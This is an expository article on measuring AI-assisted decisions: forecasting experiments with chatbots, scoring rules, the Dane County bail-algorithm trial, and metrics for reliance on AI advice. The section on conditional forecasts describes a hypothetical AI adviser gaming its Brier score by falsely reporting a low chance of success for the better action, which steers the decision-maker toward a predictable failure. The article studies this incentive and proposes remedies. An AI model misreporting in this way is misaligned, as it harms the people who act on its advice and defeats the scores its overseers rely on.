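Better reasoning is a doubtful explanation for the gain, because a chatbot instructed to reason badly produced it too. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people deliberate more. To keep engagement similar, they required everyone, including the control group, to message their chatbot at least once. But the control group's chatbot refused to forecast, which gave people little reason to continue. The paper reports no measure of time or effort, so it can't rule out that people with the other chatbots tried harder than the control group.

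It seems more likely that both assistants gave people a rough sense of scale. Few people know, for example, how many commercial flights operate on a given day. The biased assistant's own forecast was 46% too high when the researchers asked it directly, yet its users had the lowest error in the table on that question. Being wrong by half adds little error on this scale if many people in the control group are wrong by far more. Most of the biased assistant's advantage came from its users giving fewer wildly wrong answers.

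The scoring also did not measure overconfidence, the biased assistant's worst fault. Someone who is certain of a number gets the same error as someone who guesses it. To find out whether an assistant makes people overconfident, researchers would have to ask for probabilities or ranges and score them with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

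Prizes can also distort forecasts. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) recommends paying participants by the same rule used to judge them. Schoenegger and colleagues paid $100 to three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate. A prize for finishing near the top encourages bold guesses, although drawing the winners at random weakens that incentive.

Luck could still explain the gain despite the 991 participants, because they all answered the same six questions. The better test is whether the gain is consistent across questions. The superforecaster assistant beat the control on five of the six, and its average lead of 0.21 is about 2.8 standard errors when the questions are treated as the sample, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. The evidence for a difference between the two assistants is much weaker. Without the hash rate question, the superforecaster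 assistant's lead over the other assistant is significant when participants are treated as the sample, but it is only about 0.7 standard errors across the five remaining questions.

A follow-up could test reasoning more directly by giving people new questions without the chatbot. People who had only copied the chatbot's numbers would show no gain. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes a similar test of whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking with an AI about related ones.

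### How many questions a fair comparison needs

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6. An honest forecaster says 0.6 and an overconfident one says 0.9. The Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, gives these penalties:

| | Event happens (60%) | Event does not happen (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Says 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

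On a single question, the overconfident forecaster wins 60% of the time but loses by more when the event doesn't happen, so does worse by 0.09 on average. The difference between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.294. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.294/√*n*, so it takes about 43 questions for 0.09 to equal two standard errors. With only six questions, the overconfident forecaster finishes ahead 23% of the time.

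With 43 questions, an evaluator has only an even chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors, because the observed difference falls below its true average about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 86 questions.

Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. If one forecaster reports the true chance *p* and the other is off by *d*, the average difference reaches two standard errors after

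*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

If an event's true chance *p* is 0.6, a forecaster who says 0.7 is off by 0.1, and detecting the error takes 384 questions. Differences between good forecasters are often about this small. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. If every event had a 0.6 chance and the better forecaster always said 0.6, a gap of 0.020 would take 192 questions to reach two standard errors. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test of an AI system against the market consensus on 64 prediction markets. The system's developers acknowledged that 64 were too few to tell the two apart.

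These figures assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. A single surprise in the economy can settle questions about interest rates, share prices and unemployment. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 43 questions are worth about 8, and no number of questions is worth more than 10. At 0.02, it takes 301 questions to match 43 independent ones.

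When the researchers in the assistant experiment asked the biased assistant directly, its forecasts were too high on all six questions, while the superforecaster assistant's were too low on five. If most of the quantities had been unusually high that month, the biased assistant would have looked better on several questions at once.

Researchers can at least give the groups with and without AI the same questions and equally skilled people. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups of baseball fans discussed and forecast 34 games in chat rooms, and half of the rooms included AI agents. The researchers switched which rooms had agents after every question, so the same people forecast with and without them. But 34 games are still too few to reliably reveal even the overconfidence of a forecaster who says 0.9 when the right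 forecast is 0.6.

An evaluator still has to choose a scoring rule, however many questions the forecasters answer. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* found that conclusions about forecasters of world events vary greatly with that choice. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 5%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 15%. The Brier score favors the 0.1% forecast because it is closer to 5%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It favors the 15% forecast, whose average penalty is 0.05 above that of a 5% forecast, compared with 0.15 above for the 0.1% forecast. This is because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecaster who gave the disaster almost no chance if it then happens. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters may well prefer the logarithmic score.

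### Checks that need no outcomes

Evaluators can find some faults without waiting for events to happen, by asking related questions and comparing the answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes these conditions:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- Two wordings of the same question get the same probability.
- If one event implies another, it is no more probable than the other.
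- The probabilities of two events add up to the probability that at least one happens plus the probability that both do.

A forecaster who breaks the rules of probability scores worse than necessary. Suppose someone gives a 0.6 chance that a bill will pass and a 0.6 chance that it will not. One forecast will earn a Brier penalty of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Giving 0.5 to both would have made the total 0.50. Both totals are the same whether or not the bill passes, so the evaluator knows before the vote that the forecasts could have been better.

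Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question satisfies all four conditions but provides no information. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier example satisfies the first condition by saying 0.9 for the event and 0.1 for its opposite. A chatbot could also adjust a user's numbers until they add up, without improving the beliefs behind them. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, so the simplest checks probably reveal little about the best current systems.

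Another shortcut is to compare forecasts with a prediction market's price before the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a system can score perfectly on this test by finding the price and copying it. The paper recommends giving systems the price and measuring how much they improve on it, but this measurement requires waiting for outcomes.

### People forecasting with AI in 2026

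Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot study of 77 people in Berkeley, who worked in teams of three. They forecast questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams worked alone and others had one of four language models. Each person entered their own forecasts on ten of the 30 questions. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

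| | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming concludes that the benefit of AI depends on how people use it, and that curiosity, intellectual humility and skill at taking other perspectives predict who will use it well. The nine people who reasoned with the model scored better than all four models, while those who used it to check a guess scored worse than they would have by forecasting 50% every time.

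This is weak evidence about styles of use, because Ming assigned the styles afterwards, and the groups with the best and worst scores had only nine people each. Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who did not avoids this problem. Weighted by group size, the people with AI averaged 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 of those without, and much worse than the models alone. The questions were also live on Polymarket, so anyone who copied the market price would have scored about 3.5 without any reasoning.

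The scores within groups are also surprisingly similar. The confidence interval for people without AI implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Yet if someone correctly gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 7.6 points in their score. Ming acknowledges that the variation was low and is preparing a larger, preregistered study.

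*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well prediction markets of people, AI traders or both forecast whether scientific findings would replicate. In most fields, the combined markets did about as well as the AI-only markets or better. They had the lowest error of the three in one field, but the human-only markets beat them in others. The study measures absolute error, which can reward exaggerated forecasts when the answer is yes or no. In one event, the AI-only market predicted three findings correctly and the combined market two, a difference that a single finding could reverse.

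### Where AI forecasters now stand

AI systems have improved greatly since the assistant experiment. Schoenegger and colleagues recount that in 2023 GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a strategy that used no information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best came from the company Cassi AI. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions.

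Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares professional forecasters and AI systems on the same current questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) states that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

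Beating a market is harder. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on questions that come from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entrants on these questions with a forecaster who copies that price. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

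With so many entrants, some will lead for a while by luck. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives an example, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved. In July, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard.

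This progress makes a person's score harder to interpret. Anyone can now forecast about as well as a superforecaster by copying a good system's forecasts, so an evaluator who wants to know what the person adds must compare their score with the system's.

### When the forecast decides the action

Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test in AI. These are forecasts of what will happen if something else happens first. People who ask for advice usually need conditional forecasts because they want to know how likely each option is to succeed if they choose it. Such forecasts are hard to score because only the chosen option produces an outcome, a problem that also affects data on bail decisions.

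Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. A decision-maker asks an adviser for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast with the Brier score. If the adviser honestly reports 0.6 and 0.1, the decision-maker takes A, and the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the decision-maker takes B, so the false forecast for A is never scored and the average penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

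The Brier score is proper when the forecaster can't affect which event gets scored. Here the adviser can reduce the part of the penalty that comes from the event's uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable failure. The adviser would still look well calibrated, because actions it gave a 10% chance of success would succeed 10% of the time. If developers trained an AI adviser on such scores, the training would reward steering whether or not they intended it.

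Paying advisers for improving on earlier forecasts does not solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind has not improved. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

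Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore the adviser's incentive to report honestly by choosing at random, giving every action some chance, and dividing the chosen action's score by its chance. Suppose the decision-maker takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the adviser reports honestly, A contributes 0.9 × (0.24/0.9) = 0.24 to the average penalty and B contributes 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.09, for a total of 0.33. The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by changing which action is more likely to be chosen. Reporting 0.05 for A now raises the total to about 0.63.

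Every action must have some chance of being chosen, because an adviser has no reason to be accurate about an action that the decision-maker will never take. The decision-maker must therefore sometimes take an action that looks worse, which in this example lowers the success rate from 60% to 55%. If B has only a 1% chance of being chosen, the success rate is 59.5%, but the decision-maker must multiply B's penalties by 100. About once in a thousand decisions, B will be chosen and succeed, and an honest adviser will receive a penalty of 81. That one case makes up about a quarter of the expected penalty over all thousand decisions, so the scores take much longer to become informative. In medicine, deliberately giving some patients the treatment that looks worse would also be hard to justify outside a trial.

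**Paying in shares.** Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider a decision-maker who always follows the adviser's recommendation. They show that the adviser's reward must then work like shares in the result. An adviser who receives a fixed payment for each success will recommend A, because it succeeds more often. To get an honest probability as well, the decision-maker can sell shares at a rising price, so that the adviser buys until the next share costs more than it is worth. One rule of this kind gives an adviser who reports probability *r* a score of

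*ry* − *r*²/2,

where *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and higher is better. Recommending A and reporting 0.6 earns 0.18 on average. Exaggerating A's chance to 0.9 earns 0.135, and recommending B honestly earns 0.005.

This rule lets the decision-maker always take the best action, but they learn less from the adviser. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty about anything in the outcome except the expected payoff of the recommended action. A doctor might also want to know the risk of a particular side effect, but an extra reward for predicting it well would encourage the adviser to recommend treatments whose side effects are easy to predict. The adviser also has no incentive to report accurately on the rejected actions.

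Shares are better for motivating an adviser than for measuring one. An adviser whose best option has a 30% chance of success earns only 0.045 on average for perfect advice, a quarter of what the adviser in the example earns, because the options are worse. The score also depends on whether the action succeeds, so it brings back the luck evaluators were trying to remove.

Two papers propose other remedies. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more forecasters compete, with one's gain equal to the others' loss. If two forecasters know the same things, steering the choice to B reduces both of their penalties and gives neither an advantage. The paper proves that the decision-maker can then always take the best action. Equal knowledge matters because, as the solar example shows, an expert who knows more than a rival can profit by steering the choice to an option the rival is wrong about. *Proxy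 Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something related that people will observe whichever option they choose. For example, the energy company could score forecasts of next year's sunshine and wind speeds and still invest in the better option every time. This works only as well as those measurements predict profit.

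## Bail decisions: when the outcome of the other choice is never seen

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go home to await trial, and many courts give the judge a risk score. If the judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decision selects which cases have an observed outcome, or label.

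Court records don't contain a judge's error rate, because they can't show what detained people would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 140 of them commit new crimes. Anywhere from 0 to 300 of the people detained could have committed no new crimes if released. The 140 means little by itself, since the judge could have reduced it to zero by detaining everyone. An algorithm's errors are just as hard to count, because judges detain some of the people it would have released.

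### The Dane County experiment

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a field experiment to get around this problem. They studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple algorithm that adds up points for a person's age and criminal record. It gives one six-level score for missing court, another for new crimes, and a warning flag for violent crime. For example, missing two or more court dates in the past two years adds four points toward the score for missing court. A second formula, which accounts for local resources and tolerance of risk, turns the scores and flag into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the options are a signature bond (release without a deposit) and cash bail.

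Earlier studies compared courts before and after they adopted the PSA, and the results conflict. Ben-Michael and colleagues' *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* describes two studies that found more releases with no change in missed court dates or new crimes, one that found fewer missed court dates and fewer new crimes, and one that found a lasting rise in missed court dates. Other things can change in a court over the same period, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the score.

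In Dane County, a computer calculated the PSA for every case, and the researchers randomized whether the judge saw it. Imai (2025), in a talk of the same title, dates the randomization from mid-2017 to 2019. The judge had the police affidavit in either case, and could also hear from the defense lawyer about the person's family and job. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 943 without the PSA and 948 with it:

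| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but agreement alone is not evidence of better decisions.

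Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, while some given signature bonds stay in jail because another authority wants them held. Cash bail is therefore not the same as detention, and the missing outcome is what a person given cash bail would have done with a signature bond.

### Comparing error rates that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct if it fits what the person would do on a signature bond. In their main analysis, a person offends if police arrest them for a new crime, so undetected crimes don't count. A signature bond for someone who then offends is a *false negative*. Cash bail for someone who would not have offended is a *false positive*. The loss is

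share of false negatives + *w* × share of false positives,

where *w* is how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. If *w* is 1, the loss is simply the share of wrong decisions.

False negatives are on record, but false positives are not. Random assignment makes it possible to compare them anyway. Here are invented counts for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
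|---|---|---|
| Released, offended | 140 | 145 |
| Released, did not offend | 560 | 575 |
| Cash bail, would have offended | unknown | unknown |
| Cash bail, would not have offended | unknown | unknown |
| All cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would not offend if released. Call this number *N*. The judge alone released 560 of them, leaving *N* − 560 false positives, and the judge with the PSA released 575, leaving *N* − 575. Whatever *N* is, the PSA led to 15 fewer false positives. It also led to 5 more false negatives, so there were 10 fewer errors in total.

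The number of false positives in each group is still unknown. *N* must be at least 575, because that many people in the second group stayed out of trouble, and at most 855, because 145 others in that group did not. The judge alone therefore made between 15 and 295 false positives. The experiment *identifies* the difference between the groups, meaning that enough cases would determine it exactly, but it only *bounds* each group's error rate.

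This argument assumes that the PSA affects people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told people their scores and this changed those people's behavior. It also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later ones. A judge who learned to assess risk the way the PSA does would do so in both groups, and the experiment would understate the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make carry-over between cases less likely, but this would not prevent that kind of learning.

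Nobody let the PSA make decisions by itself, so comparing it with the judge is harder. Cases where the two agree don't affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. When the judge releases someone against the PSA's recommendation, the person's later behavior shows which was right. But when the judge imposes cash bail on someone the PSA recommended releasing, nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released without it. These cases made up 9.4% of the group without the PSA, so the difference in false positives could lie anywhere in a range 9.4 percentage points wide. Combining both groups and using what is known about each case narrows the range to 6.0 points. The same method can bound the errors of any other algorithm if researchers can calculate its recommendation for every case.

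### What the experiment found

Sooahn Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives the estimates behind the paper's charts. In percentage points, with equal weight on both kinds of error, they are:

| | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with PSA, minus judge alone | +1.8 (standard error 1.8) | +2.4 (2.2) | +4.2 (3.6) |
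| PSA alone, minus judge alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| PSA alone, minus judge with PSA | −5.8 to +0.2 | +4.2 to +10.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The ranges in the last two rows come from the missing outcomes, and sampling error widens them further.

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not improve the judge's decisions, but the 95% confidence interval for its effect on the total error rate runs from a decrease of about 3 percentage points to an increase of 11. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a small improvement or a substantial harm is possible. They calculate that an experiment with 2,000 cases has a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and that an 80% chance would require about 7,600 cases.

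The estimates also use each person's record to predict the outcome, which removes some of the luck, much as AIVAT does in poker. But this reduced the standard error only from 3.64 points to 3.59, probably because a person's record doesn't predict well whether they will offend.

There is stronger evidence that the PSA alone gives more false positives than the judge, and this difference is statistically significant. The difference in all errors is not statistically significant, even though its whole estimated range is above zero. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Shin warns that the data are meant to illustrate the method, not to support conclusions about the PSA. The paper's abstract states its findings without that warning.

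**Differences between groups.** The PSA had no significant effect on the judge's errors among white, non-white, male or female defendants. It raised agreement by 7.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for non-white ones, but the 4.9-point gap has a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Used alone, the PSA gave significantly more false positives than the judge among non-white and male defendants, and significantly more errors in total among non-white defendants. The comparison was less clear for white and female defendants. This does not establish that the PSA treats the groups differently, because the same underlying effect can produce a significant result in one group and an unclear one in another.

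**A language model as judge.** Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an older open language model, decide each case from the facts the PSA uses. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's and produced more false positives in every group. But the judge also had the affidavit and heard from the lawyer, so the two did not decide on equal information. The prompt also instructed the model to weigh unnecessary detention against crime but did not specify how much weight to give each.

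### How much each error matters

The weight *w* determines who should get cash bail. If a person's risk of offending is *r*, the expected loss is *r* from releasing them and *w*(1 − *r*) from cash bail, so release is better when *r* is below *w*/(1 + *w*). With equal weights the threshold is 50%, so cash bail for someone with a 40% risk counts as a bad decision. Someone who thinks a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive would set *w* to 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 20%.

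Neither the judge nor the PSA was required to use a risk of 50% as the threshold for cash bail. A recommendation of cash bail at a risk of 30% might come from a good estimate of the risk and a low tolerance for crime, but it affects the error rate in the same way as a recommendation based on a bad estimate. The problem is worse for violent crime. Few defendants go on to commit it, so with equal weights nearly every cash bail decision is an error, and the harsher decision-maker almost always has the higher error rate. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) report that the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge on violent crime and on missed court dates.

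Because people disagree about *w*, Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison for values from 0.01 to 100. The judge was significantly better than the PSA alone when *w* was at least 1.78. A *w* of 1.78 implies releasing everyone whose risk is below 64%. When *w* was lower than 1.78, the result was unclear. The PSA was not significantly better at any value.

They also tested a rule of never setting cash bail, which beat the judge once *w* was above roughly 2. So at nearly all the weights where the judge clearly beats the PSA, this rule clearly beats the judge. The judge was also more lenient than the PSA. In the cases the judge decided alone, the judge set cash bail 25.2% of the time, while the PSA recommended it 36.5% of the time. A high enough *w* favors the most lenient rule, so the judge's advantage over the PSA is weak evidence that the judge is better at telling who is dangerous.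 A fairer test would be to raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge set it, and then compare their errors.

### When luck averages out

This measure can count good decisions as errors, like the one that marks a doctor wrong whenever a treated patient turns out to be healthy. Suppose a judge releases 1,000 people who each have a 5% risk. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, all 1,000 decisions are right, but the measure will count about 50 of them as errors.

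Wrong grades do not favor either side in a randomized comparison. If the judge makes the same decisions with the PSA as without it, each group of 1,000 will have about 50 errors, which cancel when the groups are compared. If the judge instead needlessly sets cash bail for 100 of the 1,000 without the PSA, about 95 of those 100 would not have offended and 5 would have. The expected number of errors is then 95 among those 100 plus 45 among the other 900, or 140. The difference of 90 is the expected loss from the 100 bad decisions. With enough cases, the difference in error rates measures the difference in decision quality, even though many individual grades are wrong.

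Averaging does not make the comparison fair when the judges' defendants carry different risks. Suppose a second judge also releases everyone, but each of this judge's 1,000 defendants has a 30% risk. These decisions are all correct too, but about 300 of them count as errors. The first judge would have only 140 errors even after setting 100 needless cash bails, and so would look more than twice as good as the second. Adding more cases would make this false result look more certain.

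*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) proves a result that explains both cases. When there are two options, any loss of this kind that data can identify ranks decision-makers in the same order as some ordinary loss based only on what actually happened. For the bail measure, the ordinary loss adds 1 for each release that ends in an offense and subtracts *w* for each release that does not. The two losses differ by *w* times the share of people who would not offend if released. That share is the same for all decision-makers with the same cases, but it varies between caseloads.

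The same caution applies to comparisons by race and sex. A higher error rate for one group of defendants may mean only that their behavior is harder to predict. Comparing the judge with and without the PSA inside each group is still fair, but the size of the improvement depends on the group's risk. Releasing 100 people instead of setting cash bail reduces errors by 90 if their risk is 5% and by 40 if it is 30%. An algorithm that corrected the same number of needless cash bails in both groups would appear to help the lower-risk group more than twice as much.

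### Why use the unseen outcome at all

Ben-Michael and colleagues chose this measure because it is hard to judge decision quality from ordinary trial results. If arrests fall after judges start using an algorithm, the judges may be choosing better or just setting cash bail more often. Linking each decision to what the person would have done if released separates these explanations. The measure also fits the PSA's purpose, which is to predict behavior on release, and the comparison needs no assumptions beyond those built into the experiment.

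The drawback is that the measure ignores the effect of cash bail on risk. Suppose two people each have a 60% risk if released. Cash bail would cut the first person's risk to 10% and leave the second's at 60%. With equal weights, cash bail scores better for both, although it would burden the second person without reducing their risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Taking both outcomes into account raises a dispute about whether harm done should count for more than harm not prevented. Critics of giving harm done more weight use the example of Russian roulette with two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. Suppose choosing the first gun earns a full point if the player would have survived only with that gun, and choosing the second earns half a point if the player would have survived only with the second. If the two outcomes are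 independent, the first gun earns 5/42 on average and the second earns 3/42, so a player following the rule would choose the deadlier gun.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can make sense in court. Suppose 1/6 of defendants would offend if released and 1/7 would offend on cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents an offense by 14% of defendants and causes one by 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release. This is a fair defense of unequal weights, but nobody can check whether the outcomes are independent, because each defendant gets only one of the two decisions.

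Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose scoring each decision by the outcomes of both choices, in a way that can be estimated from data. They apply the score to a second randomized trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files and assume that, among people with the same file, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the person would behave, so people who got one decision can stand in for those who got the other. The Dane County comparison did not need this assumption. The Utah analysis also requires that the researchers' software, which uses a language model to process the affidavits, capture whatever in the text influenced the judge.

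In Utah the judges were much harsher than the PSA. They set cash bail against its recommendation, without seeing it, in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 9.4% in Dane County. The finding that the PSA is harsher than a judge therefore does not carry over to other courts. The missing outcomes are also a much larger problem in Utah, since bounds like those for Dane County would have to allow for either outcome in more than half the cases.

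## Following AI advice: agreement against good judgement

Most laboratory experiments on AI advice don't have the missing outcomes found in bail studies, because the researchers choose cases whose correct answers they already know. In a typical design, each participant answers a case, sees the AI's recommendation and answers again. The researchers can then see every change of answer and whether it was an improvement, but the usual way of grading these changes gives participants credit for luck.

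### Grading by hindsight

Agreement is a poor measure, because a person and an AI can agree without either influencing the other. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. The clinicians and the AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans, for example, tended to stick to their first answers, which limited any benefit from the AI.

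Researchers therefore try to measure appropriate reliance, which usually means following the AI only when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured it and finds little consensus on how to do so, but keeps the usual definition.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a common scoring system that covers only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ and one of them is correct. One percentage is how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and another is how often they kept their own when the AI was wrong. Keeping a wrong answer counts as under-reliance, and giving up a correct one counts as over-reliance.

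This scoring is fair if people could have worked out who was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) shows why it is unfair when they could not. Suppose two loan applications are identical and an AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the AI in the first case and rejected its advice in the second, although nothing distinguished the two applications.

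People who decide badly can also score well under this definition. Fok and Weld imagine that Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes, with accuracies of 80% and 50% on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations are so clear that both can always tell when it is right. Both follow it exactly when they should and so have nearly perfect reliance, but Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake gets 55%.

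Fok and Weld prefer to call a person's reliance on an AI appropriate when the person can expect the AI to do better than they would. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned a standard of this kind into formulas in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. They agree on 60 and are right on 55 of those. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 25 and the person on 15. The AI alone therefore gets 80 right and the person alone gets 70.

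The person can also see whether each image is sharp or blurred, and this is a useful clue to who is right:

| Disagreements | Cases | AI right | Person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image | 28 | 21 | 7 | Follow the AI |
| Blurred image | 12 | 4 | 8 | Keep own answer |

An ideal decider who knows these rates follows the AI on sharp images and the person on blurred ones, and gets 55 + 21 + 8 = 84 right. Following the AI on a sharp image is the right decision even in the seven cases where the AI is wrong, because the decider cannot tell those seven from the other 21.

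The usual scoring counts the seven cases in which the ideal decider follows the AI's wrong advice as over-reliance, and the four blurred images on which it rejects the AI's correct advice as under-reliance. The ideal decider follows the AI's correct advice in 21 of 25 cases (84%) but keeps the person's correct answer in only 8 of 15 (53%). A researcher who saw those two percentages would probably conclude that this decider trusts the AI too much.

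### Two ways to lose

Guo and colleagues write reliance as a probability, which they call the *reliance level*:

γ = Pr(*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ).

Here *a* is the final answer, *y*ᴬᴵ is the AI's recommendation and *y*ᴴ is the person's first answer. The ideal decider follows the AI in 28 of 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 70%. A higher or lower level is a mistake only if it reduces the expected payoff.

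To measure that reduction, let *y* be the truth, *S* the payoff from an answer, and *v* everything the decider can see before choosing, including both answers. Guo and colleagues compare four expected payoffs:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of always keeping the person's answer and always following the AI: *R*₀ = max{E[*S*(*y*ᴴ, *y*)], E[*S*(*y*ᴬᴵ, *y*)]}. In the example it is 80.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of an ideal decider who has the same information as the people being tested and picks the better answer in each case: *R* = E[max{E[*S*(*y*ᴴ, *y*) | *v*], E[*S*(*y*ᴬᴵ, *y*) | *v*]}]. Here it is 84.
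- The *mis-reliant benchmark*, *R*ᵐ(γ), is the most that anyone with a reliance level of γ could expect. To earn it, they would follow the AI in the cases where its expected advantage is greatest until they had used up their share.
- The *behavioral performance* is what people actually earn on average: *B* = E[*S*(*a*, *y*)].

The difference Δ = *R* − *R*₀ is the most that a person and an AI can gain by combining their answers instead of always using the better of the two. In the example it is 4. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

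reliance loss = [*R* − *R*ᵐ(γ)] / Δ

discrimination loss = [*R*ᵐ(γ) − *B*] / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

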